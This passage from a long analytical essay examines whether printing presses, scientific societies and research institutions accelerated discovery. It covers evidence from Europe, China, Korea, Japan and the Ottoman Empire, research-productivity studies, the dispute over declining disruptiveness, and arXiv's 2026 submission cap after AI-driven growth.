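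Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2017), in *How the medium shapes the message*, studied the birthplaces of people famous enough to have biographies in many languages of Wikipedia. They also used distance from Mainz. Cities that adopted printing before 1500 were the birthplaces of a larger number of famous scientists and artists around that time, but the number of famous politicians was not clearly higher. The researchers conclude that printing changed who got into the historical record, so these counts are not a reliable measure of discovery. An astronomer whose tables sold across Europe was much more likely to be remembered than one who left a single manuscript.

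A cleaner test of access cost comes from the twentieth century. During the Second World War, the US government let American publishers reprint German science books without the copyright owners' permission. The price of one huge handbook of organic chemistry fell from $2,000 to $400. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2021), the economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared these books with Swiss books in the same fields, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral. Scientists writing in English began to cite the German books much more often than the Swiss ones. A 10% price cut was associated with roughly 40% more citations. Many of the new citations came from researchers near libraries that had bought the reprints, including those at less wealthy universities.

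Here the knowledge stayed the same and only the cost of getting it changed. This supports the idea that cheap books speed up research, though a citation shows only that somebody used a book, not that they discovered anything. The scientists of the 1940s were also trained and employed, and they already knew which books they wanted. Few people in 1480 were in that position, so the first cheap books probably took longer to have an effect.

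### Readers, printers and the next press

Printing reinforced itself mainly by creating readers. Buringh and Van Zanden argue that lower book prices made learning to read cheaper and more worthwhile, and that having more readers increased sales, which let printers lower their prices again. Printing also helped spread its own technique. After instructions for casting type appeared in print, a town could set up a press without anyone who had learned the secret from Gutenberg's circle. Among German-speaking cities that still had no press in 1517, those near Mainz were no more likely than others to get one by 1600.

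The press itself improved much less. By one estimate, metal screws and other refinements had made it three or four times as productive by the late sixteenth century, but printing workshops changed little between then and 1790. The next large gains came during the Industrial Revolution. Lord Stanhope's iron press of around 1800 was twice as fast as the old wooden one, and *The Times* of London began printing by steam in 1814.

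## Printing in East Asia and the Ottoman Empire

People in East Asia were printing almost seven centuries before Gutenberg, so if printing by itself speeds up invention, it should have done so there first. The Ottoman Empire provides the opposite test, because its Muslim subjects knew about European presses, but until the 1720s hardly anyone in the empire printed in the Arabic script they wrote in.

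### Woodblocks and movable type

Printing probably began in China in the seventh century, under the Tang dynasty. Between 764 and 770, workshops in Japan printed perhaps a million copies of Buddhist invocations and put each one in a miniature wooden pagoda. Kornicki (2025), in *Printing Technologies and Book Production in Seventeenth-Century Japan*, explains that this was a ritual. The texts were Sanskrit spelled out in Chinese characters, so probably nobody in Japan could understand them. Despite its scale, this printing did not make knowledge easier to get. A Chinese copy of the *Diamond Sutra*, dated 868, is closer to an ordinary book.

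Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), printing became a tool of scholarship. The government printed the Confucian classics, medical books and, in 1084, a set of mathematical classics, nearly four centuries before the first arithmetic book was printed in Europe. In 1088 it ordered editions of medical books in smaller characters so that more people could afford them.

To make a woodblock, a scribe wrote the text on thin paper and pasted it face down on a wooden block. A carver cut away everything except the writing, and a printer inked the block and pressed paper onto it by hand. Each block was about 45 centimetres wide, usually printed two pages, and could hold both text and pictures. The method needed no press or type, so anyone with wood, paper and a carver could set up almost anywhere.

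In the 1040s Bi Sheng, a commoner in eastern China, made movable type from baked clay. He set the pieces in wax and resin on an iron plate, printed from them, then warmed the plate to release them. Shen Kuo, an official who described the method, wrote that it was slow for two or three copies but extremely fast for hundreds or thousands. In 1298 another official, Wang Zhen, described wooden type stored on revolving tables, so a seated worker could turn the characters towards himself.

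Korean officials developed metal type the furthest. Around 1234 they used it to print 28 copies of a book on Confucian rites for government offices. The oldest surviving book printed with metal type is the *Jikji*, a collection of Buddhist teachings from 1377. In 1403 King T'aejong founded a type-casting office because he wanted to "print as many books as possible", and the Korean government cast 17 sets of metal type in the fifteenth century alone.

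### Why printers preferred woodblocks

Movable type did not replace woodblocks in any of these countries before the nineteenth century. Woodblocks were often the better choice, though historians used to treat their continued use as a failure to adopt a better technology.

One reason was the script. Gutenberg's Bible used fewer than 300 different letters and signs, while a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters and several copies of the common ones. A passage in the University of Oxford's *Movable type* argues that type was seldom practical or economical for such scripts until large-scale modern printing. *The great divergence and the economics of printing* (Angeles, 2016) also concludes that woodblocks were a rational choice for Chinese printers.

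Hippe (2015) asks why metal type led to no economic breakthrough in Korea, which had an alphabet from the 1440s. The alphabet helped printers less than one might expect. Koreans group their letters into syllables, and each piece of type held a whole syllable, so printers still needed many different pieces. Most scholarly books were also still written in Chinese.

Woodblocks also suited uncertain demand. Suppose that setting a page in type costs 60 pence, carving it costs 100, and each copy costs another penny. For 300 copies made at once, type is cheaper, at 1.20 pence a copy against 1.33. But a printer with type has to break up each page to reuse the pieces. If readers want 50 copies now and 50 more every few years, he has to set the page six times, and the average rises to 2.20 pence. With woodblocks it stays at 1.33, because he can keep the carved block. The printers in Rome whose workshop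 filled up with unsold books in 1472 could have avoided much of this problem with woodblocks by printing copies as customers came.

Japanese printers tried both movable type and woodblocks. Jesuit missionaries brought a European press in 1590, and Japanese armies brought back type from Korea a few years later. Emperors, shoguns, temples and the first commercial publishers took up movable type, and for two decades after 1600 they printed more titles with it than with woodblocks. By mid-century they had almost entirely gone back to woodblocks. Kornicki thinks the main reason was that Japanese readers wanted small marks beside a Chinese text to help them read it as Japanese, and these were easy to carve but awkward to set in type. Demand probably mattered too. Printers set the *Tales of Ise*, a literary classic, in type about ten times because they kept underestimating how many copies they could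 sell, and later editions came from woodblocks.

### Books and readers in China, Japan and Europe

According to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023), European printers published at least 3,500 editions a year in the sixteenth century, while printers in Ming China published fewer than 50, a gap of more than 70 to 1. The gap per person would be even wider, because China had roughly twice as many people as Western Europe.

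This comparison almost certainly exaggerates the difference. Buringh and Van Zanden, whose European totals are similar, counted pamphlets of under 50 pages and new editions of old books, according to Our World in Data. A Chinese publisher could sell copies from one set of blocks for decades without producing what a cataloguer would list as a new edition. If a typical European edition had 800 copies and a typical set of Chinese blocks eventually produced 5,000 (both figures are guesses), the gap in copies would be about 11 to 1. Many cheap Chinese books have also disappeared, so the true number of titles was probably well above 50 a year.

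| | Western Europe, 16th century | Late Ming China, about 1550–1644 | Tokugawa Japan, 1603–1868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | At least 3,500 editions a year | Fewer than 50 a year, probably a large undercount | More than 7,000 in a booksellers' catalogue of 1692 |
| Copies per title | Several hundred or more at a time | Unknown | Unknown |
| Prices | Falling for most of the century | Low, according to visitors | No reliable long series, but many lending libraries |
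| Readers | Perhaps 10–30% of people | Unknown | About 40% of boys and 10% of girls at school by 1868 |

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010), a study of the Ottoman Empire, is the source of the figure for European readers. The Japanese figure is the sociologist Ronald Dore's estimate of schooling for a period three centuries later, so the two can't be compared directly. For China, the historian Evelyn Rawski estimated that 30% to 45% of men could read to some degree in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but she counted people who knew only a few hundred characters.

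The evidence on prices is the weakest part of the comparison. Matteo Ricci, an Italian missionary who lived in China from 1583 to 1610, thought Chinese books were remarkably cheap. He also wrote that a carver could cut a block in about the time a European printer took to set and correct the same page. Some late Ming books carry printed prices, but these vary too much to show a trend.

There is good evidence that books could be plentiful when printed from woodblocks. Japan had no known book trade before 1600, but Kyoto booksellers listed nearly 4,000 titles in 1670 and more than 7,000 in 1692, and by 1808 Edo (now Tokyo) had more than 600 lending libraries. Publishers had found more readers, who in turn supported more publishing. In the sixteenth century, Chinese publishers made woodblock printing cheaper by adopting a plain style of character with straight strokes, which less skilled carvers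 could cut quickly. Both developments suggest that the growth of the book trade reinforced itself, but they do not show that people invented things faster.

### The story of an Ottoman ban

Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians had one by the 1560s. Both groups printed in their own scripts. Christians in Aleppo printed religious books in Arabic from 1706 to 1711. İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, set up the first press run by Muslims. He received permission from Sultan Ahmed III in 1727 and published his first book, a dictionary, in 1729.

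Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, found no authentic decree to support the traditional explanation for the delay, which is that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, on pain of death, and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Schwartz could find only two authentic sultans' decrees on printing from before the nineteenth century. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who were selling printed Arabic books, and the other gave Müteferrika his permission to print. According to Blair (2023), Schwartz traced the story of the ban to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic and made the claim in 1584 without giving evidence. Count Marsigli, an Italian who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner, had already denied in the late seventeenth century that there was any ban.

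Some restrictions may still have existed. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) cites a French visitor of the 1540s who reported that Istanbul's Jewish printers were not allowed to use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector planning a book in three languages wrote that he would have to print the Arabic part in Hebrew letters, because the Turks didn't want Arabic type. These reports concern printers from religious minorities, so they don't show that the authorities would have stopped a Muslim from printing.

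Other evidence suggests that few people wanted printed books. In 1593 the Medici press in Rome printed an Arabic edition of the medical encyclopedia by Avicenna, the Persian physician. Antoine Galland, a French scholar, saw a copy in an Istanbul bookshop in the 1670s. The bookseller couldn't sell it, although he was asking far less than for manuscripts of the same work. In the eighteenth century the press's old stock in Florence still included 810 copies of the Avicenna and 1,967 of an Arabic commentary on Euclid. Buyers may have distrusted those particular editions, since European printers often made mistakes in Arabic. But a lower price evidently didn't win over readers who valued handwriting and trusted their own copyists.

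Müteferrika gave a more practical reason for the delay. He wrote that Ottoman statesmen had often considered a press but lacked people who knew the craft. Some printing did take place during the delay. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed poll-tax receipts from the 1690s, made either for the government or as forgeries.

### Why a ruler might restrict the press

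Coşgel and colleagues also doubt the edict of 1485, but they think the sultans restricted Arabic printing in some way and had a financial reason for it. In their account, the sultans relied heavily on religious scholars to persuade their subjects to pay taxes, and the scholars' influence came from teaching in person. If people could learn from cheap books instead, the scholars would lose influence and taxes would become harder to collect.

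Suppose a sultan collects 10% of an output of 100. Printing raises output to 110, but his share falls to 8%, so he receives 8.8 instead of 10. Society is richer and the sultan is poorer. In the general version, his revenue is proportional to

θe^(γθ)

where θ is output compared with its level before the new technology, and γ measures the effect on the ruler's authority. If γ is below −1, the first 1% of extra output reduces the ruler's share by more than 1%, and he does best to ban the technology completely. If γ is negative but closer to zero, he may allow some uses and forbid others, or simply leave the technology alone. Letting Jews and Armenians print in their own scripts would be a partial restriction of this kind, and a cheap one to enforce, because an inspector could recognise forbidden type without reading a word.

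The theory explains why the same rulers adopted firearms within decades. Guns increased both the territory the rulers could tax and their power to collect. The theory also offers a reason why Europe took a different path. European kings depended less on the Church by 1450, universities had already created a market for secular books, and a printer expelled by one ruler could move to another's territory. Coşgel and colleagues argue that by the 1720s Ottoman religious leaders had lost much of their standing and the sultans relied more on powerful provincial families.

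The theory's weakness is that there is little direct evidence for the restriction it explains. Coşgel and colleagues infer the restriction partly from the decree of 1727, which compared printing to a bride being unveiled, and partly from the lack of Arabic books printed in the empire. But such books would also have been lacking if few people wanted to print them.

Output after 1727 doesn't settle whether a ban had held printing back. Müteferrika published 17 books, and others added 16 more by the end of the century. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, writes that printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. This slow growth suggests that a ban wasn't the only obstacle, but the permission covered only Müteferrika and his partner, and it excluded religious books, probably the largest market. Printers produced 278 books in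 the decade after 1831, when the government needed newspapers and schoolbooks and had allowed printing on Islamic subjects. Many later printers used lithography, which reproduces handwriting from a flat stone and so kept the look of a written page, as did the woodblocks that Japanese printers had gone back to. The first officially approved Ottoman printed Qur'an, in 1874, was a lithograph.

### Whether printing needed partners

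These cases suggest that a press speeds up invention only when other institutions use it. The usual candidates are competing publishers, competing states and scholars who are free to disagree in public. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development*, which covers research on the empire's long-run effects, describes the press as necessary but not sufficient.

Korea fits this argument well. It had excellent metal type, but the government was the main customer and often printed small runs for officials, so there was little of the competition that cut book prices in European cities. China is harder to fit, because late Ming publishers competed fiercely and the government did not require them to submit books before printing. On this view, China lacked rival states and a career for people who improved on old knowledge. Ambitious men studied for the civil service examinations, which tested the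 Confucian classics, and publishers earned much of their income from study guides.

This is plausible, but it is easy to draw up a list of partners after seeing which region industrialised. Europe, China, Korea, Japan and the Ottoman Empire differed in hundreds of ways, and five cases can't show which differences mattered. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes Schwartz's deeper objection that historians who ask why the Ottomans didn't print are still assuming that print would have revolutionised Ottoman society. Lin (2013) gives a similar warning about China, where the technology and economics of printing were very different from Europe's.

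Another view is that printing did speed up knowledge in Asia, but in fields that European lists of great inventions leave out. Li Shizhen's guide to medical substances, printed in 1596, drew on some 800 earlier works, far more than most scholars could have consulted before books became cheap. In the seventeenth century Yan Ruoqu compared old texts and showed that parts of the *Book of Documents*, a classic that every examination candidate studied, were forgeries. This is the kind of error-checking that Eisenstein credited to the European press. Japanese publishers sold farming manuals from the 1690s onwards. These are real advances, but nobody has measured whether such advances came faster after printing than before it.

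The evidence from China that printing sped up invention is mixed. The Song period, when printing first spread widely, also produced gunpowder weapons, the mariner's compass and a water-driven astronomical clock. But China's population roughly doubled in those centuries and trade expanded, so printing was at most one cause among several. Late Ming publishers produced far more books, but there was no matching burst of famous inventions.

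Some of those late Ming books were about technology. In 1637 Song Yingxing published an illustrated account of Chinese industry, from silk weaving and papermaking to mining and casting bells. He wrote in the preface that the book had nothing to do with getting ahead in the examinations. It became so rare in China that scholars reprinting it there in the 1920s had to work from a Japanese edition of 1771.

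## Organised science

Song Yingxing recorded how Chinese craftsmen worked, but no institution tested his descriptions or collected additions to them. In England, the lawyer and politician Francis Bacon had already called for discovery to become a permanent, organised activity with staff, records and a budget. In *Novum Organum* (1620) he wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had "changed the whole face and state of things throughout the world". He didn't know who had invented them (people in China had used all three first). He argued that if chance had given people so much, a deliberate search should give them far more.

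### From Bacon's plan to the first journals

Bacon described such a search in *New Atlantis*, a story his chaplain published soon after Bacon's death in 1626. Its imaginary research institute, Salomon's House, has 36 fellows. Twelve travel abroad to bring back books and reports of experiments. The other 24 work in groups of three, each with one task: searching old books, collecting craftsmen's methods, trying new experiments, arranging the results in tables, looking for practical uses, planning further experiments, carrying those out, or working out general laws. The planners use what the others have found to choose the next experiments.

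In 1660 a group of Bacon's admirers founded the Royal Society at Gresham College in London, where Briggs and Gunter had taught. It was much more loosely organised than Salomon's House. Most fellows were amateurs who paid a subscription, and the main employee was Robert Hooke, whom the Society hired in 1662 to demonstrate experiments at its meetings. Its motto, *Nullius in verba*, means roughly "take nobody's word for it".

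Robert Boyle, one of the founders of the Royal Society, described his experiments in unusual detail, including the failures, so that readers could repeat them. In 1662 he published measurements of air trapped in a glass tube. When he doubled the pressure, the volume fell by half, and anyone with a suitable tube and some mercury could check this. His air pump was much harder to copy. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer found that nobody in the 1660s built a working pump from the printed description alone. Harry Collins found much the same with lasers three centuries later.

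Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, started the *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665, two months after a similar journal began in Paris. Scholars had long sent one another news by letter, but a journal also reached people who didn't know the discoverers. It also gave discoverers a reason to publish their findings. Scipione dal Ferro had kept his solution of cubic equations secret because he could use it to win contests. As late as 1676, Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, *ceiiinosssttuv*, so that he could later prove he had found it first without revealing it yet. Unscrambled, the letters give the Latin for "as the extension, so the force". A dated article protected the author's claim just as well, and readers could use the result at once. The sociologist Robert Merton later described the basic exchange in science as researchers giving away their findings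 in return for recognition.

Organised checking of articles developed more slowly. Oldenburg chose most of them himself, and the Society put a committee in charge only in 1752. *Nature* did not require outside review until 1973.

### From spectacles to the distance of a star

The telescope is an example of how discovery and toolmaking helped each other advance. In 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on a tube with two lenses that made distant things look about three times closer. Galileo heard of it the next year and ground better lenses. By early 1610 he had a telescope that magnified about 20 times, and he used it to discover four moons of Jupiter.

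Stronger telescopes showed coloured fringes around everything. Astronomers reduced the fringes by using flatter lenses, which needed longer tubes, and in the 1670s Johannes Hevelius built a telescope about 46 metres long in Danzig. Isaac Newton used prisms to find the cause, which is that glass bends blue light more than red. He concluded that no lens could avoid the problem, so he built a telescope with a curved mirror. He published his findings about colour in the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1672.

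In 1758 the London optician John Dollond showed in the same journal that Newton was wrong about lenses, because two kinds of glass, each bending the colours differently, could cancel most of the fringes. To do this well, a lens-maker had to know exactly how much each glass bent each colour. Joseph Fraunhofer was measuring this in Bavaria around 1814 when he found hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. The lines always appeared at the same colours, so he used them as marks for his measurements and made much better lenses. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel used an instrument from Fraunhofer's workshop to make the first reliable measurement of the distance to a star. About twenty years later, the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen worked out that the dark lines show which elements a star contains, which gave astronomers a new reason to want larger telescopes.

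So the loop was real, but each cycle took decades. It doesn't seem to have sped up if we judge telescopes by width. Galileo's lens was about 4 centimetres across, William Herschel's largest mirror of 1789 was 1.2 metres, and the first Keck telescope in Hawaii, which began work in 1993, is 10 metres. The width doubled about every 36 years up to Herschel and about every 67 years after him. Width is only part of what makes a telescope good, since modern electronic detectors record most of the light that photographic plates wasted. Still, if the growth had been hyperbolic, the doubling times would have shrunk.

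### Useful knowledge and the first factories

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 economics Nobel, has the best-known account of how science helped technology. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he separates knowledge of how nature behaves from instructions for making or doing things. Instructions can work even when nobody knows why, but then they are hard to improve. Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, learned to preserve food by heating it in sealed bottles, and published his method in 1810. He did not know that the heat killed microbes. Canners kept losing batches for decades. They could calculate safe times and temperatures only at the end of the century, after Louis Pasteur's work on germs.

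In Mokyr's view, this is why earlier bursts of invention died out. Craftsmen used up the improvements they could find by trial and error, and lacked the deeper knowledge to see where to look next. In the eighteenth century, scientific societies, encyclopaedias, public lectures and journals made it much easier for people who made things to learn what scientists had found. Better techniques then gave scientists better instruments and new puzzles.

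The early factories are a problem for this account. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was a weaver, and Richard Arkwright had been a barber and wigmaker. Archimedes could have understood either man's machine. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 did depend on the discovery that air has weight, but engineers improved steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of them in 1824. Physics probably gained more from the steam engine in those years than it contributed.

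Mokyr accepts much of this, but replies that engineers adopted the methods of science before they had much use for its theories. In the 1750s, for example, John Smeaton built a model water wheel and changed one thing at a time. He found that water dropping onto a wheel from above did about twice as much work as the same water pushing it from below, and he published the results in the *Philosophical Transactions*. Few inventors were as systematic as Smeaton, though, so this is only a partial answer. The first decades of industrial growth are rather weak evidence that science sped up invention. Continued growth after about 1850 is better evidence, because dyes, electrical equipment and much of the new chemical industry depended on recent research.

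By then, companies were starting to organise research themselves. Thomas Edison opened a laboratory at Menlo Park in New Jersey in 1876, and German dye manufacturers were hiring teams of chemists at about the same time. These laboratories could test ideas on a scale no individual could match. When BASF wanted to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, Alwin Mittasch's team tried about 2,500 substances as catalysts in some 6,500 tests between 1909 and 1912. If Weitzman is right that invention depends mostly on people's capacity to develop ideas, this added capacity was important. The profits from one product could also pay for research on the next.

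### Two tests of access to knowledge

Mokyr's argument relies heavily on how easily people could obtain knowledge, and economists have found two ways to test whether this mattered. In *Flow of Ideas* (2022), Francesco Cinnirella, Erik Hornung and Julius Koschnick studied the economic societies of the German lands, clubs founded mostly in the later eighteenth century where officials, clergymen, landowners and merchants discussed better farming and manufacturing. The researchers mapped the homes of about 3,300 members and compared them with those of patent holders and world's fair exhibitors roughly a century later.

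Regions with more society members produced more patents and exhibitors. By the middle of the nineteenth century they also had more skilled mechanics, and they had set up vocational schools earlier. People may have joined these societies where business was already promising, and statistical controls can't rule that out. That would not so easily explain why regions whose members had belonged to the same society later patented in more similar fields. A rich region might patent more, but wealth alone wouldn't make its inventions resemble those of another region in the same society. Neighbouring regions might have resembled one another anyway, so this evidence is only suggestive.

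The First World War allows a cleaner comparison, because it suddenly reduced access to research for some scientists more than for others. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger made this comparison in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). From 1914 the war interrupted the exchange of journals and letters between the Allies and the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners). After the war, Allied scientists kept their former enemies out of many international meetings and organisations until 1926.

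The researchers compared how output changed for scientists who had relied on the latest foreign research before the war and for those in fields where their own country produced the leading research. After 1914 those who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less work that led to a Nobel nomination. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research by citations as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

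War also took scientists away from their laboratories, but that alone wouldn't explain why those who relied on foreign work lost more than their colleagues. This difference is the strongest evidence here that access to other people's findings raises the rate of discovery. Together with the wartime reprints of German science books, it suggests that both price and politics can limit access. Neither case shows that the rate keeps rising once people have access.

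### How fast science has grown

The historian Derek de Solla Price made the first well-known measurements of the growth of science. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961) he reported that the number of scientific journals had grown tenfold every 50 years since about 1750, which means it doubled about every 15 years. He also pointed out that if the number of scientists doubles at the same rate and a career lasts 45 years, the total who have ever lived grows eightfold during one career. At any time, then, about seven-eighths of all scientists so far are still working.

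Price called this exponential growth and summed it up as "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". He meant that the absolute increase gets larger while the percentage rate stays the same, so the growth exponent B is 0. He expected the growth to flatten into an S-curve, since otherwise the world would eventually have more scientists than people.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, repeated the exercise with four large databases and counted the total number of publications up to each year. A single exponential curve for the whole period gives growth of 4.10% a year, with a doubling time of 17.3 years. It fitted the data better than a single S-curve, but a curve whose rate changed between periods fitted better still:

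| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The growth rate roughly doubled in the nineteenth century, which would fit the idea that organised science reinforced itself. But the rate has not kept rising. At the rates in the table, the stock of publications grew more than 350-fold between 1881 and 2018, but it was growing slightly more slowly at the end of that period than before 1881. If B had been even 0.1, an increase that large would have made growth about 80% faster. B therefore looks very close to 0 for publications since 1881.

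Most of the increase probably came from having more scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 researchers over the twentieth century. After allowing for the growing number of co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found that individual scientists did not publish more, and in most cases published less.

Publication counts are also a better measure of the size of the scientific enterprise than of what it discovers. Researchers can split one finding into several short papers to lengthen their publication lists, and papers differ enormously in quality. Some research is never published. The count of papers dipped during the Second World War, when governments were spending heavily on research and keeping much of it secret.

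### More researchers for each advance

A better way to measure progress is to choose something that researchers are trying to improve and see how much effort each improvement takes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for several industries with a simple equation:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Their best-known example is the computer chip, where the number of transistors has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate has fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8% a year,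 which would halve research productivity every ten years.

Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, which multiplied it by about 3 million. A doubling in 2014 took 18 times the effort of one in 1971 but added about 3 million times as many transistors, so the extra effort doesn't mean that today's chip engineers achieve less. In the growth rule, an 18-fold fall in productivity during a 3-million-fold rise in A gives a B of about −0.2 for a fixed number of researchers. Past discoveries helped engineers a great deal, but not quite enough to keep the percentage growth rate up without more researchers.

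Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy as a whole is much worse, equivalent to a B of about −3. With a fixed number of researchers, growth would then slow even in absolute terms. They found that the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant. The chip figure is more trustworthy, because economists measure innovation across a whole economy as the part of growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, which includes many things besides ideas. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund later applied the same method to data from Germany and China and also found falling research productivity, according to the blog Nintil.

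Some critics reply that researchers may have moved on to new products, so a study of any one product will find diminishing returns even if research as a whole is doing well. Bloom and colleagues included the economy-wide estimate partly to answer this, since it should also include gains from new products. How fully it includes them depends on how well official statistics record things like better software and free search engines.

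One explanation for falling research productivity is that scientists have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". In a 2009 study of American inventors, he found that they were receiving their first patent at older ages, working in larger teams and moving between fields less often. In separate work, he found that the average age at which people produced great inventions or made discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize rose by about six years during the twentieth century. Textbooks and reviews shorten the training by leaving out dead ends and simplifying proofs, but apparently not enough to offset the growth in what scientists have to learn.

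### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive". They used a score called the CD index, which depends on whether later researchers who cite a paper still cite the older work it was based on. If they don't, the paper has presumably replaced that work. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula as

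CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B (not the growth exponent) is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If these are 6, 2 and 12, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Curry and Waltman (2026) report in *Disruption eruption* that the average score fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010.

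Holst and colleagues noticed that losing a paper's reference list from a database can raise the paper's score to the maximum. In the example, all eight papers that cite it would then count towards F, nothing would count towards B or R, and the score would jump from 0.2 to 1. They found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left these out of the published histograms, although Park's team had included them in the averages. Holst's team looked up 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents that a database listed as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some. Older records were more likely to have this fault, so the average score would fall as record-keeping improved, even if science didn't change.

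Papers with a score of 1 made up only 4.3% of the original data, but they add 0.043 to the average, and Park's team puts an average paper's score at 0.040. However, the critics couldn't tell which papers in that database lacked references, so for this check they removed every paper with a score of 1, including any that really were disruptive.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics had done most of their work with a much messier database. About a fifth of the items that Park's team could classify in it were not research, including obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the original database, which had references for 45 of them. Park's team then ran the critics' statistical model on the original data. The score still fell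 by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, almost as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title, which now claimed only that data faults "can partially drive" the decline. Their university, VUB in Brussels, still reported that almost the entire decline disappears, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, called the remaining decline large. The milder title seems about right. Faulty records account for some of the decline, but outsiders cannot easily check how much because the original database is not public. Curry and Waltman do not take a side. They argue that research of this kind should use open data, and that journals should publish criticism much faster, since this critique took three years to appear.

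Growth in citations could lower the score even if the records were perfect. Scientists now publish more papers with longer reference lists, so older work picks up more citations. If R in the example rises from 12 to 32, the score drops from 0.2 to 0.1, although the paper and its direct influence are the same. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the index falls over time for this reason. The Economist reports that, in their reanalysis, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park's team replies that most of the decline happened before the period Petersen's team studied.

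*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Funk, Park and Leahey also co-wrote, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies use versions of the same index and would share its faults. A few don't use citations. One of these analysed the wording of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010, and others found declines in cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints. Exceptions to the decline include fetal surgery and AI research after 2014. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tests several disruption indices and finds substantial limitations in each. It proposes judging an index by whether it can pick out papers already known to be disruptive, and whether it does so better than a simple count of citations.

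A 2025 study of 41 million papers found that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same. That steady number matters more for self-reinforcing progress than the falling average score. If it is right, breakthroughs have accumulated linearly while the number of researchers and papers has grown exponentially. The AI researcher François Chollet has used a similar observation to argue against an intelligence explosion. The finding counts against the singularity reading, but it depends on the disputed index, so the research on chips is firmer evidence of diminishing returns.

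### When checking becomes the limit

Researchers rely on other people to check their papers, and AI has recently made writing papers much faster than checking them. ArXiv is a free online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the number took nearly eight years to double and then about two to double again.

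A shrinking doubling time is characteristic of hyperbolic growth, but these are counts of papers, and nobody has shown that discoveries doubled as well. The September submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting how much each person could submit. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it. AI has removed that limit, and the new policy is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

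The cap of two papers a month applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Avasthi (2026) objects more fundamentally that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, so a productive researcher can lose half a month's allowance to one rejection. But without some limit, good papers would have to wait in the same queue as a growing number of poor ones.

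Laplace's astronomers faced the same kind of limit. If checking is a tenth of the total work on a paper, AI that did all the rest instantly could raise output at most tenfold, unless checking also got faster. arXiv's cap on submissions per author doesn't speed up checking or affect people who submit one or two papers a month. In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

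## Whether growth sped up over the long run

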